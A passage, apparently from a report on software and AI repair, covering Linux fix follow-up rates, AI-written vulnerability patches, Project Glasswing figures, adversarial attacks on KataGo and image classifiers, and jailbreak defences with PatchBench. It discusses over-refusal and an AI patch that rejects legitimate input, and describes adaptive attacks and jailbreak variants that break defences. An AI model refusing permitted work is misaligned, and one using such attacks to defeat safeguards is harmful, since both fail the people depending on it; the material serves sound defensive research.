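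The median fix is six lines long. Fixes written from 2018 to 2023 averaged 0.076 follow-ups within two years, or about one for every 13 fixes. The share of fixes that needed any follow-up is lower, because some needed several. The count combines patches that left a flaw open with patches that broke something else. It probably misses some incomplete patches in particular, since a developer who finishes an incomplete repair may name the change that introduced the original flaw instead of the repair.

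Follow-ups also keep arriving for years. Beale found 0.024 follow-ups per fix after 30 days, 0.052 after 180 days, 0.076 after two years and 0.084 after three. Each doubling of the wait adds roughly the same number. Only about a third of the follow-ups that typically appear within two years arrive in the first month, so a team that has heard no complaints by then has not waited long enough for most of them. The kernel's fixes did not improve with practice either, as the two-year figure stayed between 0.071 and 0.079 for every year of fixes from 2018 to 2023.

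Beale found that fixes needed about 1.14 times as many follow-ups as other changes of equal size and age, even though whoever writes a fix has just studied the fault. Without that adjustment, fixes from 2021 to 2025 averaged fewer follow-ups within two years than other changes (0.077 against 0.124), but they were also much smaller, with a mean of 14.5 lines against 48. The study does not establish why fixes needed more follow-ups at equal size and age. They may go into code that had already proved hard to get right.

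### Old patches under a better search

These rates barely moved for seven years and then jumped in 2026. Beale compared the number of fixes to code more than six months old with the number expected for its age. The ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.15 from 2018 to 2025, then reached 1.5 in the first quarter of 2026, 2.5 in the second and 3.9 in the third. Part of this rise is only apparent, because developers had become better at naming the change they were repairing and the rate had already drifted up slightly by 2025. After allowing for both, Beale puts the third-quarter figure at about 3.0, with a range of 2.5 to 3.4. The rise was similar for earlier fixes and for ordinary code.

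If people suddenly find faults in an old patch three times as often, they have most likely become better at searching, since the patch itself hasn't changed. Changes elsewhere in a program can also expose a fault that used to be harmless. The rise was largest for the oldest code, which people had had the most time to search. It was also larger in the core of the kernel than in drivers, although developers had reviewed and tested the core more heavily.

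Beale suspects AI tools, on strong but circumstantial evidence. In the third quarter, developers declared some AI help in 30% of the fixes to older code. Fixes from first-time kernel contributors rose from 258 in the last quarter of 2025 to 3,149. The ratio is still about 2.1 without the declared AI fixes, but the kernel's maintainers believe that far more developers use AI than declare it.

The earlier figure of 0.076 follow-ups per fix therefore partly reflected how hard people had looked. A 2019 patch that went six years without a follow-up had held up only against the searches people could do at the time.

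The newest fixes moved in the opposite direction. For fixes to catalogued vulnerabilities, follow-ups within 90 days fell from 0.044 per fix in 2025 to 0.025 per fix for those written between May and August 2026. Other fixes showed a similar drop. The newer fixes may be better, since many repair old, isolated defects and developers wrote or checked some of them with AI. But the number of follow-ups within 30 days hardly changed, at about 29 a month in 2025 and 24 to 37 a month in mid-2026, while the number of fixes doubled and then tripled. This could also happen if a roughly fixed number of people check recent fixes and everyone else has moved on to old code. Who writes fixes, or how they record them, may also have changed.

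The number of follow-ups to the fixes of mid-2026 should show which of the first two explanations is right. If people have merely put off looking, follow-ups will climb back to the usual level within a year or two, and if the fixes are better, follow-ups will stay low. Until then, there is reason to be cautious, because developers fixed three times as many faults in older code between April and September 2026 as in the same months of 2025, and a smaller share of the fixes recorded any testing. The share that named a reviewer fell only from 54% to 49%, but the share that named someone who had tested the fix fell from 12% to 7%.

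### The cost of a chain of repairs

A follow-up is itself a fix, so it may need a follow-up of its own. Let μ be the mean size of a fix, in lines, and R the average number of follow-ups that each fix needs. The original fix costs μ lines. Its follow-ups cost μR on average, their follow-ups cost μR², and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total for one bug is

w = μ + μR + μR² + ... = μ / (1 − R)

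For the kernel from 2018 to 2023, μ was 14.4 and R was 0.076, so w was 14.4 / 0.924, or about 15.6 lines. Failed fixes added only about 8% to the work. The formula assumes that follow-ups are about as large as other fixes and fail about as often. The median size was seven lines both for fixes to catalogued vulnerabilities and for their follow-ups, which is consistent with the assumption about size.

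If people go on finding faults in older code at three times the former rate, R over five years would rise from 0.09 to 0.17. The work per bug would then rise by about 10%. Larger increases would matter more:

| Rate of finding faults in older code | R over five years | Total work per bug, as a multiple of the first fix |
|---|---|---|
| Former rate | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 3 times | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 7 times | 0.33 | 1.5 |
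| 14 times | 0.61 | 2.6 |

If each fix needed one further fix on average (R = 1), the expected total number of fixes would be infinite. Beale estimates that this would take 20 to 25 times the old rate, kept up for years without undiscovered faults running low.

Developers would run out of time long before that. About 63% of fixes to ordinary code are to code more than six months old. If that part triples and the rest stays the same, the number of newly found bugs grows to 0.37 + 3 × 0.63, or about 2.3 times its former level. Longer chains of repairs bring the total work to about 2.5 times its former level. Most of the extra work therefore comes from previously undiscovered flaws rather than failed patches.

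Linux may not be typical. Developers review and test it more than almost any other open-source program, though they write it mostly in C, which allows some errors that newer languages rule out. Beale could count only completed fixes, so the count leaves out reported flaws that are still unfixed. Lines of code are also a rough measure of effort. Five lines that prevent two processes from interfering with each other can take as long to review as fifty routine ones.

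### Patches written by AI models

AI models can write dozens of candidate patches in an afternoon, which is appealing when the number of flaws has grown faster than the number of people available to fix them. But someone still has to find out which patches work.

Security patches are usually checked by replaying the exploit and rerunning the existing tests. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these checks can miss. They collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects and gave them to three repair systems built on language models. Human developers had added a new test when they fixed each vulnerability, but the repair systems were not given these tests. Of the AI-written patches that passed the usual checks, over 40% failed the developers' new test.

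The developers' test is often just the original exploit with a check for the correct result added. Replaying the exploit alone normally shows only whether the program still crashes, and a program can stop crashing but still behave incorrectly.

One of the cases was a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. Its range() function lists the numbers or letters between two end points. PHP gives each type of value a code, such as 5 for a number with a decimal point and 6 for text. To check whether both end points were text, the function tested whether their codes added up to 12. But 5 and 7 also add up to 12, so range() sometimes treated a number as text and crashed.

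The PHP developers replaced the sum with a separate check on each end point, which sends mixed inputs to the part of the function that handles numbers. The AI-written patch kept the faulty sum and added a check further down that stops with an error message if either end point is not text. Both patches prevent the crash and passed all the existing tests. The developers' new test requests the range from 9.9 to "0", which should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. With the AI-written patch, this reasonable request produces an error.

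In this case the AI-written patch removed the crash but failed because it refused legitimate input. The 40% is therefore not the share of patches that an attacker could still exploit. Some of the developers' tests may also be too strict, since they can require one of several acceptable behaviours. But passing them does not guarantee a good patch. When Yu and colleagues compared the passing patches with the developers' own, a little over 70% were equivalent, and the rest had problems such as unnecessary complexity.

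A harder trial, with harsher results, came from the password-manager company 1Password. Its researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that each needed changes in several places, including flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They asked two models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for 540 patches per vulnerability. They then removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which appeared in August and which the company revised in October, gives these results for the remaining 6,080:

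| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When the prompt contained only correct guidance about the flaw and its repair, 31% of the models' patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were still fragile, because they blocked the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's text before the program evaluated it as code. The sound repair is to replace the evaluator with a restricted one, so that it no longer matters which characters the user types.

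Each attempt at a patch cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. At an average success rate of 26%, generating one clean patch would cost roughly $8 to $11. That would also produce about three bad patches, and the price does not include the work of telling them apart. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, argues that this work can remove the benefit altogether. A reviewer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written one.

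*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, describes a review by the security company Trail of Bits that found serious problems with the study. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the study's researchers used only the default reasoning settings. Excluding cases where a model appeared to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the vulnerability.

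The 86% and the 26% reflect different standards. Blocking the supplied exploit shows only that a patch handles one case, whereas a clean patch had to close every route the researchers knew of and leave the program's behaviour intact. The two figures cover different sets of patches, so the difference between them is not an exact measure, but one would expect a large gap if patches were written to stop a particular exploit.

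The study's grading is also weak. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) notes that, by the study's own account, the system that graded the patches missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds arithmetic errors and neglected earlier research. These problems would not all bias the result in the same direction, since bad instructions would make the models look worse than they are, while a grader that overlooks defects would make the patches look better. The study is good evidence that models can write many convincing but faulty patches for difficult flaws, but weak evidence for any exact rate. It is also of little use for judging how AI does on routine bugs today, because it covers only complex flaws and two models that newer ones have since replaced.

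1Password asked the model makers for comment, and its revised account includes a reply from Anthropic but none from OpenAI. Anthropic agreed with the general point that generating patches has outpaced verifying them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of reading them, and keeping experts in the particular software as final reviewers for now. 1Password concedes that its restrictions may have held the models back, and names stronger verification as the next thing to test.

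### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has used AI to look for vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and only that part of the project has a public record. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was reporting that progress in software security, once limited by finding vulnerabilities, was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

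The public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms tried to reproduce the flaw |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firms judged the flaw real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic |
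| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix after the report |

The reports went to 680 projects, and maintainers have patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The share was 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Several delays produce the drop from 37,966 to 629, and few of them involve checking whether a fix works, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that fixing is harder than finding.

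The largest drop happens before any maintainer hears about a flaw. Outside firms have reviewed only about one in six candidates, which are unconfirmed claims of a flaw, and Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step. Someone must reproduce the flaw, decide whether it affects security, and write a report that a maintainer can use. This work verifies the flaw, not the fix. A reliable exploit would make much of it quick, since running the exploit shows that the flaw exists, but judging severity and spotting duplicates still take an expert's time. Capacity is so limited that many confirmed bugs have not yet reached a maintainer.

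Once a bug is reported, the main constraint is the maintainers' time. Many are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design patches fast enough. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but the project had launched only six weeks earlier, so that average could include hardly any slow repairs.

Organisations that work on their own code have moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Good reports may also help. The German site KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service, and its article *Glasswing* (2026) says that the service had reported 120 flaws to 15 projects and that maintainers had fixed 80% of them. KIberblick credits checking every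 finding and supplying a reproducible demonstration. This is a small operation's account of its own success, but it sent each project about as many reports as Project Glasswing did, an average of eight compared with seven and a half.

Disclosure rules also affect the figures. Security researchers conventionally give developers 90 days to release a patch before publishing a flaw, and many of the reports on the dashboard are probably more recent than that. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 findings that Anthropic's ledger listed as disclosed to maintainers. The November total of 5,087 is far larger, though not exactly comparable. A flaw may be unpatched because the maintainer only heard about it last month. Patches can also go uncounted if maintainers release them without an announcement.

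Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time developers have to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. They will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that other people with AI models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw no longer stays private for three months. It allows more time for software that is hard to update, and says it will supply a patch or workaround with its reports where it can. But developers with less time to write a patch also have less time to test it, and Qi and colleagues list pressure for a rapid response among the factors behind vulnerabilities that need several patches. Anthropic has also fallen behind its existing schedule. Some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it has given their maintainers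 another 30 days.

### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has since published more details. It also keeps a ledger of *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from each finding. A hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding since recording it, but not that the finding was correct.

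The most detailed criticism is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. It counts only 217 fixes, not 629, and notes that the ledger gained just 15 fixes in the two months when the project added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick found that the two totals count different things. The ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", whereas maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of patches. The ledger's slow growth may reflect late bookkeeping as much as slow repair.

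VulnCheck's claims about the quality of the findings are better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed, and the firms had reviewed only 17% of all candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also counts bugs as valid if someone had already reported them or if the maintainers don't intend to fix them. By November the ledger contained more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws between October and November after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

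The 94.2% also does not apply to the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, which may include false alarms. Some of these come from a free scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents the service as a response to the shortage of human reviewers. Maintainers can choose to receive findings that no human has reviewed, but they then have to check them themselves. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

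The dashboard's stages don't show whether a patch worked. "Patched" means that maintainers released a fix after receiving the report. The fix may not cover every way to trigger the flaw, and users may not have installed it. If these patches fail as often as the ones Li and Paxson studied, about 44 of the 629 are incomplete and about 31 have broken something else.

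## Adversarial training against opponents who adapt

A maintainer who patches a reported flaw usually has to wait for somebody else to find its variants. Adversarial training makes that search part of the repair. Developers attack a machine-learning system while training it, then train it further on the failures they find.

### How adversarial training works

For an image classifier, the procedure goes like this:

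1. The developers take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, an algorithm searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier as wrong as possible. It usually takes several steps and recalculates at each one which way to shift every pixel.
3. The developers adjust the network's weights so that it gives the changed photographs their correct labels.
4. They move on to the next batch and search again from scratch, because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

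The search is expensive. With ten steps per photograph, training takes roughly ten times as much computing as usual.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard mathematical form in the late 2010s:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. δ is a change to the pixels, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all those that shift no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The loss L grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. The inner max selects the permitted change that gives the highest loss for one photograph. E averages that loss over all photographs, and the outer min selects the weights that make this average as small as possible.

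If developers could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss on a photograph would be a guarantee that no permitted change does worse. For a large network they can't, for the reasons that make verification NP-complete. Their search returns some harmful change, which we can call δ*, and all they know is that

L(θ, x + δ*, y) ≤ max_(δ ∈ Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the left-hand side. Suppose the search finds a change that raises the loss to 0.3, while another permitted change would raise it to 4. The developers see 0.3 and conclude that the network is doing well on this photograph. The left-hand side can also fall because the network has become harder to search, even though all the harmful changes remain. Certified robustness avoids this by calculating an upper limit on the right-hand side. Neither side of the inequality covers changes outside Δ, such as turning the photograph by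 a few degrees.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A *fixed test* is a set of attacks or questions chosen before the fix and not changed in response to it. In an *adaptive test*, the tester knows the fix and searches for failures that survive it. The first XFS patch would have passed a fixed test that replayed a count of a million, but it would have failed an adaptive test by someone who had noticed the signed integer.

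In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by spoiling the information that attack algorithms use to choose their next step. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The two remaining defences used adversarial training.

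By 2020, most people who proposed a defence also reported an adaptive test of it. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues took thirteen such defences from top conferences and got past all of them. The original tests had often not really been adaptive, for example because the designers had attacked only one component of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that variants of simple, known attacks had regularly broken published defences.

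Evaluation improved as reviewers came to expect designers to seriously attack their own defences, and researchers agreed on a standard set of automated attacks and a public ranking. These attacks compute new adversarial examples for every classifier, so they are much harder to withstand than a stored set of pictures. But they aren't tailored to the particular defence, so a good score is still only an upper limit on the classifier's robustness.

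Scores on the ranking have improved slowly. One common benchmark uses tiny photographs in ten categories and lets the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. An ordinary classifier gets almost none of the attacked photographs right. Madry's adversarially trained network got a little under half, and by 2024 the best networks got roughly three-quarters. On larger photographs in a thousand categories, the best score that year was about 60%, with the attacker allowed half as large a shift. These gains are against one narrow kind of change, and the best classifiers still fail on a quarter or more of the attacked photographs.

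### A champion program that lost to a weak player

Image classifiers may be an unfair test, because they make many mistakes even without an attacker. Go programs play far better than people, so researchers have used them to test whether highly capable systems are also robust.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to play out possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a visit, and a few dozen visits per move are enough for superhuman play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, which he began with a two-stone head start, according to *'인류 대표'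 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not read the weights. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker learned to get KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used about 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

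The researchers fixed this weakness with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when passing can no longer affect the result. The new version played about as well as the old one, winning 461 of their 1,000 games with search. The researchers then trained another attacker against the new version. It never won by the passing trick, but it found a more serious weakness.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This *cyclic attack* won over 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play, and 72% at ten million steps. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, who capture the small group inside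 the ring first.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, contrasts the two flaws. A programmer could state exactly when passing is safe, so a few lines of code removed that flaw for every position. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for judging rings of stones, so KataGo's developers had to repair that flaw through training.

### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be a favourable case. The program was already far better than any human, whereas image classifiers and language models often struggle to match people. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, which leaves far fewer options than editing a photograph or writing any text. Go is also zero-sum, so playing well and resisting attacks are in principle the same goal. Finally, the researchers knew exactly which flaw they were trying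 to repair, the cyclic attack, and a person can explain both the attack and the defence to a beginner.

KataGo's developers had been trying the most direct repair since December 2022. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and they started a small share of these games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions that showed the cyclic attack. The repaired program never lost to the old attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the repaired program, using 8% as much compute as the defence had used, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% though its strategy changed only slightly. The 92% was probably measured with a fairly shallow search, since at 4,096 search steps the best attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 version and 75% against the May 2024 version.

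Between those two versions, KataGo's developer had added positions from the latest attackers to the training games. The May 2024 version still lost to a new attacker that built a larger, longer ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, so KataGo would have been open to attack even if the cyclic flaw had been completely fixed.

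The second repair took nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. To preserve its ordinary skill, KataGo played only 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, but the final version still lost 66% of its games to the version it started from. Against the attackers used in training, the repair looked successful. With moderate search, each round's KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against, and the final one beat all the attackers from earlier rounds.

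The researchers then trained a new attacker, starting from a copy of the first one saved before it had learned the cyclic strategy. They trained it against only the final version of KataGo, not the intermediate ones. With less than 5% of the compute used to train that version, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps. It also learned a cyclic attack, but in a shape that the nine rounds had not covered.

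Tseng and colleagues' third idea was to replace the convolutional network that KataGo used with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate any point to any other in a single step. They trained a Go program with this design from scratch, and it reached roughly the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

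Without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 search steps. After retraining, it won 78%, even at 65,536 steps. A test using only the original attacker would have made the new design look like an almost complete fix. The result shows that convolution is not the sole cause of the flaw, but it does not rule out a fix through some other design.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Search steps per KataGo move | Games the attacker won |
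|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Original | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2024, trained on known positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024, trained on known positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | From the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
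| After nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped, especially when KataGo searched further. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help it much. Gift attacks also worked less well against deeper search. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. Someone who tested only the new attacker would have concluded that eight times as much search solves the problem.

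### Why more examples have not been enough

David Wu, KataGo's creator, said in an interview published by Go Magic in March 2026, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. The improvement came from adding more examples by hand, but Wu called the underlying problem "still unsolved".

His explanation starts from a rule of thumb that Go players use to judge whether a group can survive. The rule looks at the corner points around an enclosed space, and it works for ordinary groups but can fail for groups that loop back on themselves. Such loops are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so the network probably treats them like ordinary groups. A person usually grasps the exception after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of each kind of case. There are far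 too many kinds to cover, because the size of the ring, the space inside it, the free points around every group and the number of groups can all vary in combination. With enough examples the network is right most of the time, but an attacker can still search for the cases it gets wrong.

Tseng and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They found that training against any fixed attack took little computing, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the class. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a faster way to generate varied attacks would help a great deal. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

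Later work on network design is encouraging but inconclusive. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and its measure of the attack's success fell from 70% to 24% on 24 games from the original cyclic attacker. However, this was a fixed test, and the pure transformer's drop to 2.5% on such a test did not last once the attacker was retrained.

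KataGo has changed since the 2024 experiments. Its website lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, describes a new transformer-based design that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Only training attackers against the new networks could show whether the cyclic flaw is gone, because a network can improve in ordinary fights and still have the flaw. The win rates that Tseng and colleagues measured can't be assumed to hold for these networks, which may be more or less vulnerable.

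### Language models

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models because the inner search for attacks is weaker. An algorithm can change a pixel value slightly and calculate the effect, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Nasr and colleagues describe automated searches against language models as slow and expensive, and note that skilled people routinely do better. A developer who trains against the attacks an algorithm finds may therefore miss others that a patient person would think of.

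Many designers of defences for language models also went back to weaker tests, using stored collections of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers of most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

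*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) is a more careful attempt. It trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other and reports fixed and adaptive tests separately. The adaptive tests measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that make a model do what it should refuse or avoid. Against three established automated attacks, the original model's rates were between 45% and 62%. After training, they fell to 7%, 10% and 25%.

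That is a large improvement. The two low figures are for attacks written in readable language, which the training mainly targeted. For the third attack, a rival method did slightly better, at 23%. All three were general-purpose attacks of a kind that Nasr and colleagues consider too weak to establish robustness, so the true rates against a determined opponent could be considerably higher.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

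One could object that these experiments hold repairs to too high a standard. Few locks are unbreakable, and manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. A repair succeeds if it makes an attack take more effort than it is worth, even if some attack still exists.

The Go figures partly support this. The attacker that beat the nine-round version took 1,401 V100 GPU-days to train, or two weeks on 100 of those chips. The "less than 5%" figure compares this with all the compute used to train KataGo, including its years of ordinary training. The nine rounds account for about 6,600 of the 28,296 GPU-days, so the attack used about a fifth as much compute as the extra training meant to prevent it. The attacker still had an advantage, but a smaller one than "less than 5%" suggests.

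Deeper search further increased the training an attacker needed. To beat KataGo at 1,024 search steps, the attacker needed slightly more than four times the training it had needed at 256, and at 4,096 it made almost no progress. But the defender has to run the deeper search on every move of every game, while the attacker only has to train once. At shallow search, the defence did not increase the training needed at all. The new attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 steps after 500 GPU-days, which was less training than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended program.

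The training is also needed only to find an attack, and others can then use it with little extra effort. A human expert studied several of the attacks and then carried them out by hand, and the original cyclic attack worked on other Go programs without further training.

Tseng and colleagues define resistance to training compute as the *minimum* compute that any training method would need to produce a winning attacker, and they point out that experiments can only put an upper limit on it. If an attack succeeds after 1,401 GPU-days of training, the minimum is no higher than that, but no number of failed attacks can rule out a cleverer method that would succeed with 100. The claim that attacks on a system require a lot of compute is therefore also universal, and as hard to verify as the claim that the system is fixed.

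Cryptographers also rely on attacks needing a lot of computing, but breaking a good cipher would take more than current technology can supply. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in a day should not get credit for that kind of security.

How much it helps to increase the computing needed to find an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain and how quickly the defender can respond. It may be enough for a Go server, where an attacker gains only a few rating points and every lost game leaves a complete record. The operator can add that game to the training data, and because defending against a known attack took much less computing than finding one, the attacker soon has to search for a new attack. This fails if the attacker needs to succeed only once or if the defender never learns about the attack.

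## What jailbreak patches break

Nine rounds of training against attackers left KataGo worse at ordinary Go. A regression like this is easy to find, because the old and new versions can play each other. Language models have no equivalent test, so developers who patch a jailbreak must choose which other behaviours to check.

A change to what a model refuses can go wrong in two ways. Some harmful variants may still get an answer, or the model may start refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. A patch that makes the model refuse everything has an H of 100%, a perfect score on any test made up only of jailbreaks. Its F is also 100%. Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing, combines the two:

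J = H − F

J is 1 for a model that refuses exactly the harmful requests, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

### Harmful variants and harmless neighbours

*PatchBench* measures both errors around real jailbreaks. The researchers collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, discarded almost half, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, flagged 6,380 answers as unsafe and compliant with the prompt. The researchers then ranked each model's flagged answers by harmfulness, read the top 200 and kept 50, for a total of 400 verified failures.

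For each failure, a language model writes 19 harmful variants, which ask for the same thing in other words, in French or Spanish, or with different spelling or punctuation. It also writes ten harmless neighbours, of which five keep the form of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five use its alarming words in an innocent question. If the original asked how to burgle a house while the owner is away, one of the first five might ask how to water the owner's plants while she is away, and one of the second five might ask which months have the most burglaries.

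The researchers tested four repairs based on *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it answers and leaves its weights alone. All four use a refusal direction r, which is roughly the difference between the activations when the model refuses and when it complies. The simplest repair, AST (activation steering), replaces the activations x with

x + αr

on every request, where α sets the strength. CAST (conditional activation steering) does the same, but only if the activations resemble those for known harmful requests. AlphaSteer calculates the change from the request itself, using a formula designed to give almost zero for harmless ones. AdaSteer varies the strength from request to request and adds a second direction that counteracts refusal on harmless requests.

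The main test used four small models, each with its own 50 failures. The harmful requests in the table are the original failures and their variants. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often use to check general knowledge.

| Model | Repair | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | None | 40.1 | 98.6 | 66.5 |
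| Qwen 3B | AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 94.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 3B | AdaSteer | 87.9 | 84.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 3B | AST | 95.6 | 66.8 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 3B | CAST | 82.5 | 82.4 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 32.2 | 99.2 | 62.0 |
| Mistral 7B | AlphaSteer | 73.2 | 95.8 | 51.7 |
| Mistral 7B | AdaSteer | 77.2 | 96.0 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | AST | 89.9 | 63.2 | 40.4 |
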